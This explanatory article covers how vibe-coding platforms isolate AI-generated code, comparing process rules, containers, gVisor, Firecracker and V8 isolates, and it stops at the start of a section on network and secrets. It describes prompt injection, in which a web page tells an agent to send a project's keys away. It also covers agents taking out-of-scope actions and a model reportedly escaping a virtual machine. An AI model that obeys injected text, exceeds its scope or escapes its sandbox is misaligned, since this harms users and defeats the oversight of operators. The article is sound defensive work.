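# Sandboxing AI-generated code in vibe-coding platforms: isolation designs and user privileges

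## What these platforms run, and with whose authority

A vibe-coding platform builds and runs software from plain-language requests, for users who don't need to read the code. A user types a request for a booking page or a to-do list, an AI model writes the program, and a working version appears on screen, often within minutes. Cloudflare's *AI Vibe Coding Platform*, a guide for companies that want to offer such a product, lists the parts it needs: a model to write the code, an isolated environment to run it in, hosting for the finished apps, and logs.

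The isolated environment is on that list because Cloudflare regards AI-generated code as inherently untrusted. Cloudflare has a commercial reason to hold this view because it sells isolation, but the argument doesn't depend on that. In a conference talk, *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code?*, Agrawal (2026) first describes the problem without reference to AI, as a service that takes code from a black box, reads little of it, and runs it with the service's own passwords and keys. Most programmers would refuse to run a snippet from a random website that way, and they should be just as careful with a model's code if nobody has read it.

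Generated code means the programs, commands and configuration that an AI model writes, along with the packages they install. The damage it can do depends mostly on where it runs and what rights it has there. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change and connect to, and how much computing power, memory and storage it can use. Without a sandbox, the code generally has the rights of whoever started it.

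### One build, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a to-do list with due dates. The platform passes the request to an agent, an AI model that writes files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop. Lovable, a widely used vibe-coding platform, says its agent gathers context from the conversation and the project, acts through tools, and checks the result before moving on. The tools include file edits, commands, web searches and browser tests.

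The agent first writes code into the workspace, the project folder it is allowed to read and write. A to-do list app might have a couple of dozen files, including the page layout, functions that add items and tick them off, and a configuration file that names the packages the app needs.

Packages are reusable code written by other people, which a program called a package manager downloads from a public registry. It fetches the packages the app lists, then the packages those depend on, and so on, so a small web app can easily end up with hundreds. Some packages include scripts that the package manager may run during installation, which means strangers' code can run before the to-do list app has ever started.

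Next the agent starts a development server, the program that serves an unfinished app and reloads it when a file changes. The server is a long-lived process that waits for connections. The platform then shows the user the running app as a live preview. Lovable's preview sits on the right side of the editor and updates as the agent works. Agrawal's example, a service that makes animations from written requests, follows much the same sequence. It copies a starter project, installs its packages, starts the server in the background, and returns a web address where the user can view the result.

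When something breaks, as it often does, Lovable offers a "Try to fix" button that has the agent scan the logs, look for the cause and attempt a repair. StackBlitz's Bolt suggests that users copy the red error text from the terminal and paste it into the chat. Either way, the model receives the error output and writes new code, which then runs. A user can repeat this cycle many times without opening a file.

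Asking permission before each command offers limited protection. In *Agentic Coding and Privacy*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a programmer asked what "arbitrary code execution" meant in the privacy statement for the agents in Xcode, Apple's programming tool. An Apple tools engineer replied that Xcode can hold back command-line tools until the user agrees, but that the agent also writes code into the project and runs it to test it: "This is code execution, and you did not write that code." Approving the command that starts the to-do list's server doesn't tell the user what the server will do.

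### Three places where the code may run

Bolt runs projects in a browser tab using WebContainers, StackBlitz's technology for running Node.js (the usual program for executing JavaScript outside a web page) inside the browser. Users have nothing to install, but the code runs on their own device, so a project can fail to start if the device is short of memory. Bolt also provides databases and hosting as online services, so StackBlitz's advertised claim that everything stays in the tab applies only to the WebContainer.

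Lovable runs the app under construction in a cloud sandbox, on a machine that the platform rents or owns, and the user sees the app through the browser. Lovable's *Not found preview or spinning up sandbox* advises people whose preview stays empty to wait a few moments for the sandbox to start.

Dyad is a desktop app for Mac, Windows and Linux, and it builds and previews the project on the user's own computer. Dyad's *Is Vibe Coded Software Secure?* presents this as a security advantage: project files, keys and the running preview stay off a hosted builder's machines, although prompts and the code in them still go to whichever model the user picks, unless the model is local too. The company has also offered a sandbox since version 0.19.0. Dyad's *Experimental Docker support and new community templates* introduced a mode that runs apps in a container, a group of processes with its own view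 of files and network. The user had to install Docker, the software that manages the containers, and then change a setting. Dyad called the mode experimental and warned that malicious code might still break out. (A sandbox escape is any route by which code in a sandbox causes an effect that the sandbox should have prevented.)

### How a program comes by its rights

A process is a running program with its own memory. The operating system records which user account it belongs to. To use the disk or the network card, a process must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls hardware, files and processes. When the to-do list's server tries to open a file, the kernel checks the process's account against the file's owner and permissions to decide whether to allow it. This check doesn't take into account who wrote the program or what the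 user believed it was for.

On Linux, a new process gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and it keeps the real user ID when it loads a different program, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*. Certain specially marked programs switch the ID used in permission checks, but a package manager is not normally one of them. So when a user opens a desktop builder that starts a package manager, and the package manager runs an install script from a package four levels down the dependency tree, the kernel gives that script the same permissions as the user's word processor.

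Code with full user privileges can do whatever the logged-in user's account can do, without a further check. It does not have total control of the machine, since the kernel still prevents an ordinary account from overwriting system files. On a personal laptop, that limit does little to protect what the owner would miss, because photos, tax returns, passwords and email belong to the ordinary account.

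An app without a sandbox has the same access rights as the person running it, according to a text published by Packt, but macOS has exceptions. Apple requires a sandbox for every app in its App Store, and its *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* explains that a sandboxed app has no unrestricted access to the user's home folder. A command-line tool inside such an app must inherit the app's sandbox, which benefits the user. Software from outside the store doesn't need a sandbox, but macOS still applies a narrower check. The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026) describes how the system stops any app from listing the contents of a protected folder until the privacy controls authorise it.

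In a 2012 talk, Apple's engineers used an imaginary app for watching grass grow to mock the older arrangement, in which apps run with all of the user's privileges. According to Nonstrict's transcript, an attacker who exploits the app can read the user's email, steal their files and get their full browsing history. The engineers were worried about attackers finding a flaw in a harmless program, but generated code may be only a few seconds old, and no one can vouch that it was harmless to begin with.

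### The to-do list on a laptop and in the cloud

GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* shows what could be exposed if the to-do list were installed and started on a laptop with no sandbox. It covers GitLab's own coding agents, which are tools for programmers rather than part of a vibe-coding platform, but they run on the user's machine in the same way. GitLab confines the agent's file-editing tools to the project's repository, but shell commands can reach files anywhere outside it. They can also make network requests and read environment variables, which are named settings that programs pass to the programs they start and often contain keys. GitLab withholds three of its own tokens from the agent, but the agent can access every other secret in the user's session.

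The comparison below extends this to things people usually keep on a laptop. The laptop column follows from the account rule, and the cloud column assumes the sandbox works.

| What the code might reach | On the laptop, with full user privileges | In a cloud sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and photos | Can read, change and delete them, except where the system asks for consent first | Only copies that the user uploads |
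| SSH keys (files that log a person in to other computers) | Can read and copy them; a passphrase protects some | Only keys that someone puts in the project |
| Cloud tokens (strings that authorise requests to an online account) | Can read them from settings files and environment variables | Only those that the project holds |
| Browser data | Can read history and bookmarks; encryption protects saved passwords and login cookies to varying degrees | None from the user's disk |
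| Local network | Can contact the router, printers, other computers, and services on the laptop itself | Not the user's; possibly the provider's internal network |
| Internet | Can contact any address, from the user's own connection | Whatever the platform permits |

Write access to files deserves as much attention as read access. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, a guide for users of Microsoft's code editor, lists shell configuration alongside SSH keys among the locations a sandbox should protect. Shell configuration runs every time a terminal opens, so a line that the to-do list's code adds there would keep running after the user deleted the to-do list.

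Code running in a cloud sandbox cannot reach the user's laptop. According to Docker's comparison of its local and cloud sandboxes, the local kind can mount folders from the host (the computer on which a sandbox runs, outside that sandbox), while the cloud kind has no access to the user's file paths, so files get in only by transfer or by copying a repository.

A cloud sandbox protects the owner's laptop very well but does little to protect the owner's project, because the code can still do a lot inside the sandbox. A sandbox on Cloudflare has a standard Linux file system, and programs in it can install more software as they run. Vybe, another app builder, keeps source files, database tables, packages, environment variables and connections to outside services in the sandbox from one session to the next. If the to-do list has real users, their names and tasks may be in those tables. If it sends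 reminders by email, the code can use the connection that sends them.

Agrawal proposes settling five questions before running any of this code: whether it can read secrets, whether it can make outbound requests or reach internal services, whether it can read outside its workspace, whether one customer's code can see or disturb another's, and whether it can loop forever or take all the memory. On the unprotected laptop, the answer is yes to every question except the one about other customers, which doesn't arise because there is only one customer.

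### Where the harm comes from

AI-generated code can cause harm without an attacker. A model can call for a package that doesn't exist, or write an endless loop that uses up the machine's resources. Agrawal also describes overly helpful code, such as code written to set up a database connection that looks through the environment for settings and in doing so reads every key stored there. Visual Studio Code warns that an agent may misunderstand the user's intent and do more than the user wanted. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports a measurement in which agents took benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1 percent, though some of those actions may not have bothered anyone. The survey also covers a review of 290 public reports of misuse by agents across 13 frameworks. The review shows that such misuse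 happens, but not how often, because it doesn't count uneventful runs.

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction and follows it. A user might ask for a to-do list in the style of a certain website, and the page might contain a sentence telling the agent to send the project's keys somewhere. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* warns that an attack on a coding assistant can expose access tokens and confidential files, or run code without the user's explicit consent. Such text can enter the build loop through the web pages, attachments and error logs the agent reads, since an outsider may have written part of any of them.

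A malicious package can cause harm even when the model does its job correctly. The model picks a plausible library and the app works, but the library's author has included code that also copies files. Model errors and malicious packages can also combine. If models tend to invent the same nonexistent package name, an attacker can register a package under that name and wait for generated code to install it.

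Some customers sign up to do harm, using the computing power and web address that cloud platforms give to strangers, often for free. StackBlitz lists bitcoin miners, malware and phishing sites as the usual abuses, and claims that running code in the customer's own browser eliminates them. This is convincing for mining, because the miner would pay for the electricity. It is less convincing for phishing, because Bolt also lets customers publish a project on a free subdomain, and a published page stays online without the browser tab that built it.

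Lastly, an intruder may get into someone else's project. Platforms encourage sharing, and Bolt lets several people edit together in real time. By taking over a collaborator's account or finding a hole in the platform's access checks, an intruder can add a line of code that the platform will then run. If the project runs on the owner's laptop with full user privileges, write access to the project also gives access to the laptop. Orchids, a builder that has since closed, had this problem.

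These sources of harm call for different remedies at the level of the model, the package registry or the login page, but they look alike at the level of the operating system. Rashidi separates what someone persuades a model to decide from what happens once the decision reaches the operating system, and notes that a well-behaved model can still carry out a dangerous action if nothing constrains it, while an attacker who controls the model gains nothing if the system blocks the action. However, the system can't block what the app needs for its ordinary work, such as deleting tasks from a to-do list.

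### Who needs protection

The user is the most obvious person at risk, and stands to lose the most when the agent runs on a laptop. Undoing the agent's work is of limited help. According to Visual Studio Code, restoring files to an earlier version doesn't reverse completed commands, network requests or deployments.

On a shared platform, the other tenants (customers who share its machines) matter too. Agrawal's rule is one sandbox per user, because a shared sandbox means a shared file system, which gives one user a path to another's code and data. The platform itself has to protect its internal network, its computing bill, and the keys with which it pays for the AI model. Outsiders with no account and no say in these arrangements are also affected when they type their details into the finished app or receive spam and phishing from the platform's addresses.

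These parties don't all want the code to run in the same place. Running it on the customer's laptop keeps the other tenants safe, and the platform nearly so, but puts the customer at risk. A cloud sandbox protects the laptop but runs strangers' programs next to one another on the platform's machines. Dyad is right that building locally keeps a user's keys off a hosted builder's servers, though it also leaves the keys on the same disk as the generated code, under the same account.

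## Separating generated code from the machine: processes, containers and virtual machines

Suppose the to-do list's server makes a system call to open tasks.json, the workspace file that holds its saved tasks. An install script from one of the packages has made the same kind of call to open the SSH key in the user's home folder. On a laptop with no sandbox, the kernel opens both files because both processes run under the user's account. A sandbox should let the server open tasks.json but stop the script from opening the key.

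The designs in use differ in which software makes that decision and in how much of the host's kernel the code can still call. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, a study of two of these designs, describes a spectrum based on how much of the operating system's work moves from the host's kernel into the isolated environment. An ordinary process with a few extra rules is at one end, and a virtual machine with its own kernel is near the other.

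### Extra rules for an ordinary process

The lightest designs run the program as a normal process on the host and have the kernel make additional checks on what it does. macOS does this with Seatbelt, which also underlies Apple's App Sandbox. A launcher starts the program with a profile, which is a set of rules about operations such as reading files and opening network connections. The kernel applies the profile to the program and everything it starts. If the install script tries to open the SSH key, the call fails because the profile doesn't allow it, even though the user's account has permission.

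Landlock does a similar job on Linux. A process gives the kernel a list of folders and what it may do in each, and from then on the kernel denies those operations everywhere else. The process and its children can add limits but can't remove them. Landlock's first version covered files, the fourth added network ports, and the sixth added limits on signals and some other communication between processes. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents on programmers' machines that requires the sixth version, which needs Linux 6.12 or later. On an older kernel the sandbox won't start, because it would enforce less than the user thinks.

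Sandlock combines Landlock with seccomp, the Linux kernel's filter for system calls. Seccomp can reject a call based on its number and simple arguments. But a program passes a file's name as an address in memory, and seccomp sees only the address, so it can block all file opening but can't distinguish tasks.json from the SSH key. Linux sandboxes therefore use seccomp mostly to block calls that the code should never need, and use another mechanism to control which files it can open.

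Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, hides files from the program it runs. It uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of some part of the system. Bubblewrap starts with an empty file tree and mounts only the folders that the launcher names, which makes them appear in the tree. The script's attempt to open the SSH key then fails because no such file exists in its view. On Windows, a program can run in an AppContainer, which has its own identity. Windows then opens a file only if the file's permissions allow both the user and the AppContainer.

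Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company uses several of these designs. Claude Code, its agent for programmers, runs commands under Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. For Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for people who may not program, Anthropic chose a virtual machine on macOS and Windows.

Process rules are the most compatible design because the code uses the host's kernel and the programs already installed there. The project folder can stay where it is, but the code works on the original files and could delete the wrong one. Sandlock can reduce this risk by capturing the program's writes separately. When the program ends, Sandlock can merge the changes into the real folder, discard them, or keep them for inspection.

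In these designs, code can reach the host through a gap in the rules or a flaw in the kernel, which both enforces the rules and handles the code's system calls. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes such code as "only one system call away from host compromise". gVisor's developers have a reason to stress this point because gVisor is an alternative to these designs, but it is accurate.

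Isolation also depends on where the program that launches commands runs. According to Anthropic, a process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so no outside process could exempt a command. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop out because the product froze when the virtual machine failed to start, but it kept code execution inside.

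### Listing what is forbidden or what is permitted

A policy can allow everything by default and list exceptions, or deny everything by default and list permissions. Agrawal compares the first approach to giving a visitor a key that opens every door in a building, along with a long list of rooms to stay out of, and the second to giving the visitor keys to only the few rooms the visit requires.

On the laptop, a policy that allows access by default might block the folders that hold the SSH keys, the browser's data and the tokens saved by a cloud provider's tool. If the user later installs another tool that stores its token somewhere the policy's author didn't anticipate, the to-do list's code can read that token. A policy that denies access by default would allow only the workspace, the JavaScript runtime and some system libraries, so the code could not read the new token.

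Omissions from an allowlist are also easier to find than omissions from a denylist. If an allowlist lacks something the app needs, the app breaks and the user complains, whereas a gap in a denylist has no visible effect until code that shouldn't have access reads the missing item. However, the complaints also tempt people to keep widening the allowlist until the complaints stop.

Real policies often mix permissive and restrictive rules. Anthropic describes a sandbox for Claude Code that allows reads and writes inside the workspace, allows reads outside it, and denies network access by default. Under those rules alone, the install script could read the SSH key, and only the network rule would stop it from sending the key away. Wang and Zheng want a stricter default that blocks the code from accessing the rest of the home folder.

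A short allowlist is much easier to write for files than for system calls. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) note in *Firecracker* that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls. They cite a study in which a typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, needed 224, along with 52 variants of a catch-all call for controlling devices. A vibe-coding platform can't know which packages the next request will bring in, so its list has to be long. gVisor's developers argue that a filter meant to suit most programs exposes most or all of the kernel.

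The permissions a build needs can also change as it runs. Installing the to-do list's packages requires network access and permission to write to the packages folder, while testing the app afterwards may require neither. Sandlock lets the program that launched the build watch for this change and tighten the rules partway through. It can also read the text of each command, but Wang and Zheng treat this only as a signal, because hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or write its own version.

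### Containers and the kernel they share

A container combines several Linux features. Namespaces give its processes their own file tree, process list and network. Control groups cap the memory and processor time they can use. A seccomp filter blocks some system calls. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes namespaces and control groups as extra fields that the kernel attaches to each process. A containerised server appears in the host's process list like any other process.

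When that server opens tasks.json, the call goes directly to the host's kernel. The filter allows it because nearly every program has to open files. The kernel then looks up the name in the container's own file tree, which usually consists of an image (a packaged copy of a small Linux system) and any host folders the operator mounted. The install script's call to open the SSH key is handled the same way, but it fails because the user's home folder isn't in the tree.

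The code can get out of the container if the operator mounted too much, or if the kernel has a flaw in a function that the system-call filter still allows. Namespaces change which resources a system call can reach, but they do little to reduce how much kernel code a container can call. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) counts more than 300 system calls through which code might attack the kernel. Agache and colleagues consider the filter the most important security boundary in a container for this reason, but they note that each call the operator blocks to improve security may also break a program.

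Control groups can stop a program from taking all the memory, which Landlock can't do. To compensate, Sandlock counts the memory that a program requests. Wang and Zheng think this is enough for buggy code but say that control groups are stronger against code meant to exhaust the machine.

Containers are popular mainly because they can run nearly all Linux software. The project is either copied into the image or mounted as a folder. With a mounted folder, the user's editor and the container work on the same files, so a change made in one appears immediately in the other.

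Linux containers need a Linux kernel, which a Mac doesn't have. Prasakis (2026) points out in *SideKernel* that container sandboxes on a Mac run inside a Linux virtual machine that Docker Desktop or a similar product supplies. The containers therefore share the virtual machine's kernel. This gives Dyad's experimental Docker mode an extra boundary on a Mac that it lacks on a Linux computer where Docker runs directly, although a mounted project folder passes through both the virtual machine and container boundaries.

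Many containers run their processes as root, the administrator account, because system package installers expect it. Unless the operator maps the container's user IDs to different ones on the host, the host's kernel also treats the container's root as root. The namespaces, the filter and the removal of capabilities (the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority) limit what that account can do. If one of these protections fails, the code may gain administrator rights over the whole host, as Young and colleagues warn.

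Docker's "rootless" mode maps the container's root to an ordinary account on the host. This makes a server safer, but on a laptop that account owns the user's personal files, such as tax returns, so an escape would still seriously harm the user. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends stricter settings for generated code, with a non-root account inside the sandbox, all capabilities removed and read-only system files.

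### gVisor's kernel in an ordinary program

gVisor, an open-source project that began at Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is a user-space kernel: the host treats it as an ordinary program with few rights, while the code in the sandbox treats it as Linux. Its developers wrote it from scratch in Go, a language that prevents the commonest kinds of memory error. Every system call from the sandbox goes to the Sentry, and the Sentry never forwards one unchanged. If its developers haven't implemented some feature of Linux, code in the sandbox can't use it.

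In a 2019 study, Young and colleagues traced what happened when a program opened a file. If the file was in one of the Sentry's internal file systems, which can exist purely in memory, the Sentry handled the call itself. If the file was on the host, the Sentry passed the request to the Gofer, a helper outside the sandbox, which opened the file and returned a file descriptor, a handle the Sentry could use to read and write. In the running example, the server gets its tasks this way, and the install script gets no SSH key because the Gofer serves only the container's own files.

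At that time the Sentry provided programs with 211 of Linux's 319 system calls while using only 55 of the host's. Those 55 did not include the calls that open files and network sockets, because gVisor's engineers had identified them as common routes of attack. An attacker who took over the Sentry would have controlled a process that could not open files by itself.

This is no longer true by default. In *Faster filesystem access with Directfs*, Ranjan (2023) explains that the Gofer now gives the Sentry descriptors for the container's mounted folders, and the Sentry opens files within them itself, which is considerably faster. The Sentry is not allowed to follow symbolic links (files that point to another path), and the rest of the host's files are not visible to it. Ranjan concedes that gVisor now relies less on system-call filters and more on Linux's own isolation of file systems. Operators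 can still have the Gofer do all the file work, as before, according to gVisor's *Security Model*.

To reach the host through system calls, code would have to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then, with only the Sentry's limited permissions, a flaw in the host's kernel. The two kernels share no code, so the same flaw is unlikely to work on both. This reasoning comes from gVisor's developers, but it follows from the design. It applies less fully to apps that use a graphics processor. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* mentions that the sandbox relays operations on these processors to the host's own drivers, which gives the app some contact with the host's kernel. Root inside gVisor can change only the Sentry's imitation of the system time and kernel settings.

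gVisor can't imitate Linux perfectly, and compatibility was long the main worry about it. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compares it with ordinary containers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company that uses sandboxes to train coding agents. Ordinary containers produced the correct result in 86.78 percent of 74,379 test cases from real software projects. On the same cases, gVisor produced the correct result in 85.18 percent at first and 86.91 percent after engineers fixed the problems they found.

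Most of the remaining failures occur under both systems and come from unreliable tests and badly prepared environments. The large comparison covers package managers that vibe-coding platforms use, including npm for JavaScript. But the engineers measured the final figure on the same cases they had used to find the faults, so a project outside the collection may still run into a missing call. The systems can also differ in processor use without producing wrong results. Tencent's engineers found that tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, used 96.6 percent of a processor core under gVisor and almost nothing in an ordinary container.

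gVisor can take in a project folder as a mount, as a container does. gVisor's *Filesystem* describes an alternative, a writable layer on top of the mounted folder that receives all changes and leaves the originals untouched. The platform then has to copy out whatever it wants to keep.

Two other changes to gVisor since 2019 matter to platforms. Its default way of intercepting system calls, Systrap, doesn't need a processor's virtualization features, so gVisor runs well inside ordinary cloud virtual machines. *Blink and it's back* (Chen, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's work on saving a running sandbox to files, with its processes, memory and open connections, and restoring it later on another machine. This suits platforms whose users leave in the middle of a project.

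### Virtual machines with a kernel of their own

A virtual machine uses features of the processor to run a second complete kernel, the guest kernel, in its own memory. On the host, a program called a virtual machine monitor imitates the devices that the guest kernel needs, such as a disk and a network card. On Linux, a part of the host kernel called KVM controls the processor's virtualization features.

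Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short functions for its cloud customers. Lambda's first design used containers to separate functions belonging to the same customer, but Agache and colleagues write that different customers' functions always ran in different virtual machines. Amazon wanted to keep that stronger boundary without the bulk of QEMU, the usual virtual machine monitor, which had more than 1.4 million lines of code and could emulate over 40 devices. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines and emulated only a network card, a disk, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller.

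In a Firecracker microVM, the to-do list's request to open tasks.json goes to the guest kernel, which looks up the name, checks the permissions and locates the contents on the disk. If the contents aren't already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests the blocks that hold them from its virtual disk. Firecracker then reads those blocks from an image file on the host, without receiving the name of the file the program asked for. When the install script tries to open the SSH key, the guest kernel searches the guest's own disk, which doesn't contain the user's home folder.

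Firecracker lets the guest read and write numbered storage blocks, but not open files in a shared host folder. Its engineers chose this design for security, because file systems are large and complicated programs, and block access exposes much less of the host's kernel to attack.

To escape a Firecracker virtual machine, code must exploit a flaw in Firecracker's device emulation or in KVM. Amazon added the jailer to limit the damage from a flaw in the emulation. This wrapper confines the Firecracker process to a nearly empty folder and 24 system calls, with further limits on their arguments. The jailer helps much less against a flaw in KVM, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

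A second kernel lets the host allow far fewer system calls. A platform that filters generated code directly has to allow for programs it has never seen, and an ordinary Ubuntu system needs 224 calls. When the code runs under a guest kernel, it can use all of Linux there, while the host's kernel has to serve only Firecracker, whose engineers know exactly what it needs and allow it 24 calls. gVisor achieves the same thing with the Sentry. A strict allowlist is practical in both designs because it only has to cover one known program.

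Root also has a different meaning in a microVM, where it is an account in the guest kernel with no powers outside it. Code with root can load drivers, rewrite the guest's firewall or break the guest kernel, and Firecracker's design assumes that the guest kernel may be hostile. On the host, the whole virtual machine is one process with few rights. A platform can therefore let an agent install anything as root.

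Code with root access in a virtual machine can bypass any limit that the guest kernel enforces. Of the six isolation mechanisms Anthropic lists for Claude Cowork's virtual machine, only two operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if code gained root. A platform that gives its agent root therefore has to enforce the limits it relies on from the host.

Kata Containers lets developers package code as an ordinary container, then runs it inside a light virtual machine with its own kernel. *gVisor*, a guide from Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on Kubernetes (a system that manages containers across many machines), shows that one line of configuration selects gVisor or Kata for the same workload. The usual direct way of forwarding a port from the sandbox doesn't work under either, so a live preview needs a separate router.

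A microVM has a separate kernel, but its monitor isn't necessarily small. Kata can use QEMU, as in one of the guide's examples, or a smaller one such as Cloud Hypervisor. gVisor's developers say that whether their product is safer than a virtual machine depends on which device code the host exposes, and that virtualization hardware alone makes a system neither more nor less secure.

Since 2020, developers have started using Firecracker to run AI agents, which its designers didn't plan for. Prasakis names E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the commercial services that run agents in microVMs. An agent's sandbox needs a package manager and a server that stays up, whereas a Lambda function might last a few seconds. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a design for running agents in Firecracker that uses vsock, a direct channel between host and guest, so that the guest gets only the connections the host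 offers.

MicroVMs need more from the hardware than gVisor does. They can run inside another virtual machine, as in Agent Sandbox's example with Kata, but the outer machine has to support this, and many rented ones don't. Tencent's engineers chose gVisor partly because, they say, microVMs must run directly on physical machines, which overstates the requirement.

### The shared folder on a desktop

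Exchanging whole disks works in a cloud, where the platform prepares the disk and collects the results. On a laptop, people want the agent's changes to appear in their own editor, so most desktop designs include a shared folder, which Firecracker's engineers left out.

SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, mounts whatever folder the user starts it from. It uses VirtioFS, a protocol for sharing a host's files with a virtual machine. Prasakis warns that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in that folder. Claude Cowork mounts the folder that the user selects and offers three modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion.

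With a shared folder, software on the host again has to handle file names chosen by untrusted code. Anthropic warns that the host must work out where a symbolic link leads before checking the path, because a link inside the permitted folder can point outside it. Kata has the same weakness in principle. A commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, noted in 2018 that it also lets the guest mount folders across the boundary.

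Sandboxed code can also affect the user's machine later, through the files it changes. If the to-do list's code adds a line to the project's start script, and the user then starts the project from an ordinary terminal, that line runs with the user's full privileges, even though the virtual machine's isolation never failed. Reading the changes before running them outside the sandbox would help, but users of vibe-coding platforms seldom read code.

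A separate kernel also hides the code from the computer's owner. Companies often install software that monitors their computers for suspicious processes. Anthropic reports that such software detects only one opaque process where Claude Cowork is running, so administrators have to export event logs from inside the virtual machine and read them afterwards.

### V8 isolates and WebAssembly

V8 is the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js. An isolate is an instance of V8 with its own memory and global variables, and one process can hold many isolates. WebAssembly is a compact format that programmers can compile languages such as Rust, Go and C into. A WebAssembly module can read and write only the memory its runtime assigns it.

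Code in either environment can't make system calls and can call only the functions that the surrounding program supplies. In Agrawal's example, a small generated function receives a logger and a database connection limited to the current user's records. If the to-do list were such a function, it would fetch its tasks through the database connection, and tasks.json would not exist. Code that tried to read the SSH key would have no function for reading it. Cloudflare's version can provide files but keeps them in memory, so lasting data has to go into a database.

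This is the purest form of a default-deny policy. Its weak points are the engine and the supplied functions. A flaw in the engine can give the code the rights of its host process, including access to any other customer's isolate in that process. A supplied function can allow too much, for instance by accepting queries about other users' data.

Code can also infer a neighbour's secrets through side channels such as timing. Agache and colleagues write that running many workloads in one process forces difficult compromises between what the code can do and how well the system resists such attacks. Chrome addresses this by giving each website its own process.

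Isolates suit small functions far better than whole apps. Amazon rejected them for Lambda because customers may upload any Linux program. Agrawal's animation service uses a container because its builds need a full Linux system. He recommends choosing the type of sandbox for each step, so an agent might test a function in an isolate and then build the app in a container. Bolt's WebContainers are more capable than most isolates and can run a whole Node.js project, but they can't run programs compiled for Linux.

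### Whether a shared kernel is good enough

Podala Narasimha argues that an ordinary container is too weak for generated code, because a single flaw in the shared kernel is enough for the code to escape, and recommends gVisor or Kata instead. *Tracekit Box* makes the same argument, noting that a kernel flaw in one container affects all of them. This seems right for a public platform, where anyone can open an account and try an exploit as often as they like, and success would expose every other tenant on the machine.

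Wang and Zheng, by contrast, assume that hostile code may run on a programmer's own computer, but they trust the host's kernel and explicitly exclude flaws in it. The harms they list are a mistaken deletion, a stolen SSH key, and a connection to an attacker's server. None of these requires a kernel flaw, and a well-chosen rule can stop each one.

They also point out that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. A sandbox light enough to wrap around each command can allow network access for the install step and block it for the next, whereas a virtual machine around the whole session tends to give every command the same rights. A microVM with the entire home folder mounted and an open network connection would protect the SSH key less well than a Landlock policy that permits access only to the workspace.

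There is some evidence that exposing fewer kernel functions helps. Agache and colleagues cite research in which only 3 percent of kernel bugs were in frequently used parts of the code. If that holds generally, a filter that blocks rarely used calls also blocks access to many of the bugs. But generated code, with its hundreds of packages, sometimes needs one of those calls.

Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but declines to say the same of Seatbelt, which also depends on a shared kernel but enforces a specific policy in it. He thinks that how Seatbelt compares with microVMs depends on the threat model and deserves its own study.

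Sandboxes that share the host's kernel are a reasonable way to protect one person's laptop from a confused agent or a crude malicious package. They are less suitable against more skilled attackers, because a malicious package or code written by a capable model can include a kernel exploit. Trail of Bits reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) that a model skilled at hacking had broken out of an ordinary virtual machine built on QEMU and KVM, but not out of Firecracker. If some models can break out of an ordinary virtual machine, it is hard to justify leaving kernel flaws out of the threat model for code they write.

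These designs can also be combined. Firecracker's jailer and the restrictions around gVisor's Sentry add a second barrier, using the same namespaces and system-call filters that containers use. A desktop tool could likewise apply Landlock inside its virtual machine to keep an install script out of the parts of the project the script doesn't need.

The comparison below omits two risks common to every design. The code can misuse anything the platform puts inside the sandbox. It also shares a physical processor with other software, so the host needs separate measures against side-channel attacks.

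| Design | What separates the code from the host | What it can run | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process (Seatbelt, Landlock, bubblewrap, AppContainer) | A policy that the host's kernel enforces | Nearly anything installed on the host | The host's kernel; the original project files; whatever the policy's author overlooked |
| Container | Namespaces, control groups and a system-call filter in the host's kernel | Nearly all Linux software | The shared kernel (on a Mac, the kernel of the Linux virtual machine); mounted folders |
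| gVisor | A user-space kernel, with a filter and namespaces around it | Most Linux software, with occasional missing calls and timing differences | The host's kernel, if the Sentry also has a flaw; graphics drivers, if the app uses them; mounted folders |
| Firecracker | A guest kernel, the processor's virtualization features and a small, jailed monitor | Linux software, on machines that support virtualization | KVM; the monitor's few devices; any channel the host opens |
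| Kata Containers | A guest kernel and a monitor that varies with the setup | Linux containers, with some changes to networking | The hypervisor; the monitor, which may be as large as QEMU; mounted folders |
| Desktop virtual machine (SideKernel, Claude Cowork) | A guest kernel under Apple's or Microsoft's virtualization software | Linux software, but not Mac or Windows programs | The virtualization software; the shared folder, including files that the user later runs outside |
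| V8 isolate or WebAssembly | A language engine that offers no system calls | JavaScript and code compiled to WebAssembly; no native programs | The engine; other code in the same process; the functions that the platform supplies |

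## Limiting what generated code can reach: network, secrets and data

Even a microVM that code can't escape doesn't protect what the platform puts inside it from the code running there. If the sandbox holds the app's user records and has unrestricted internet access, the code can send those records to outsiders.

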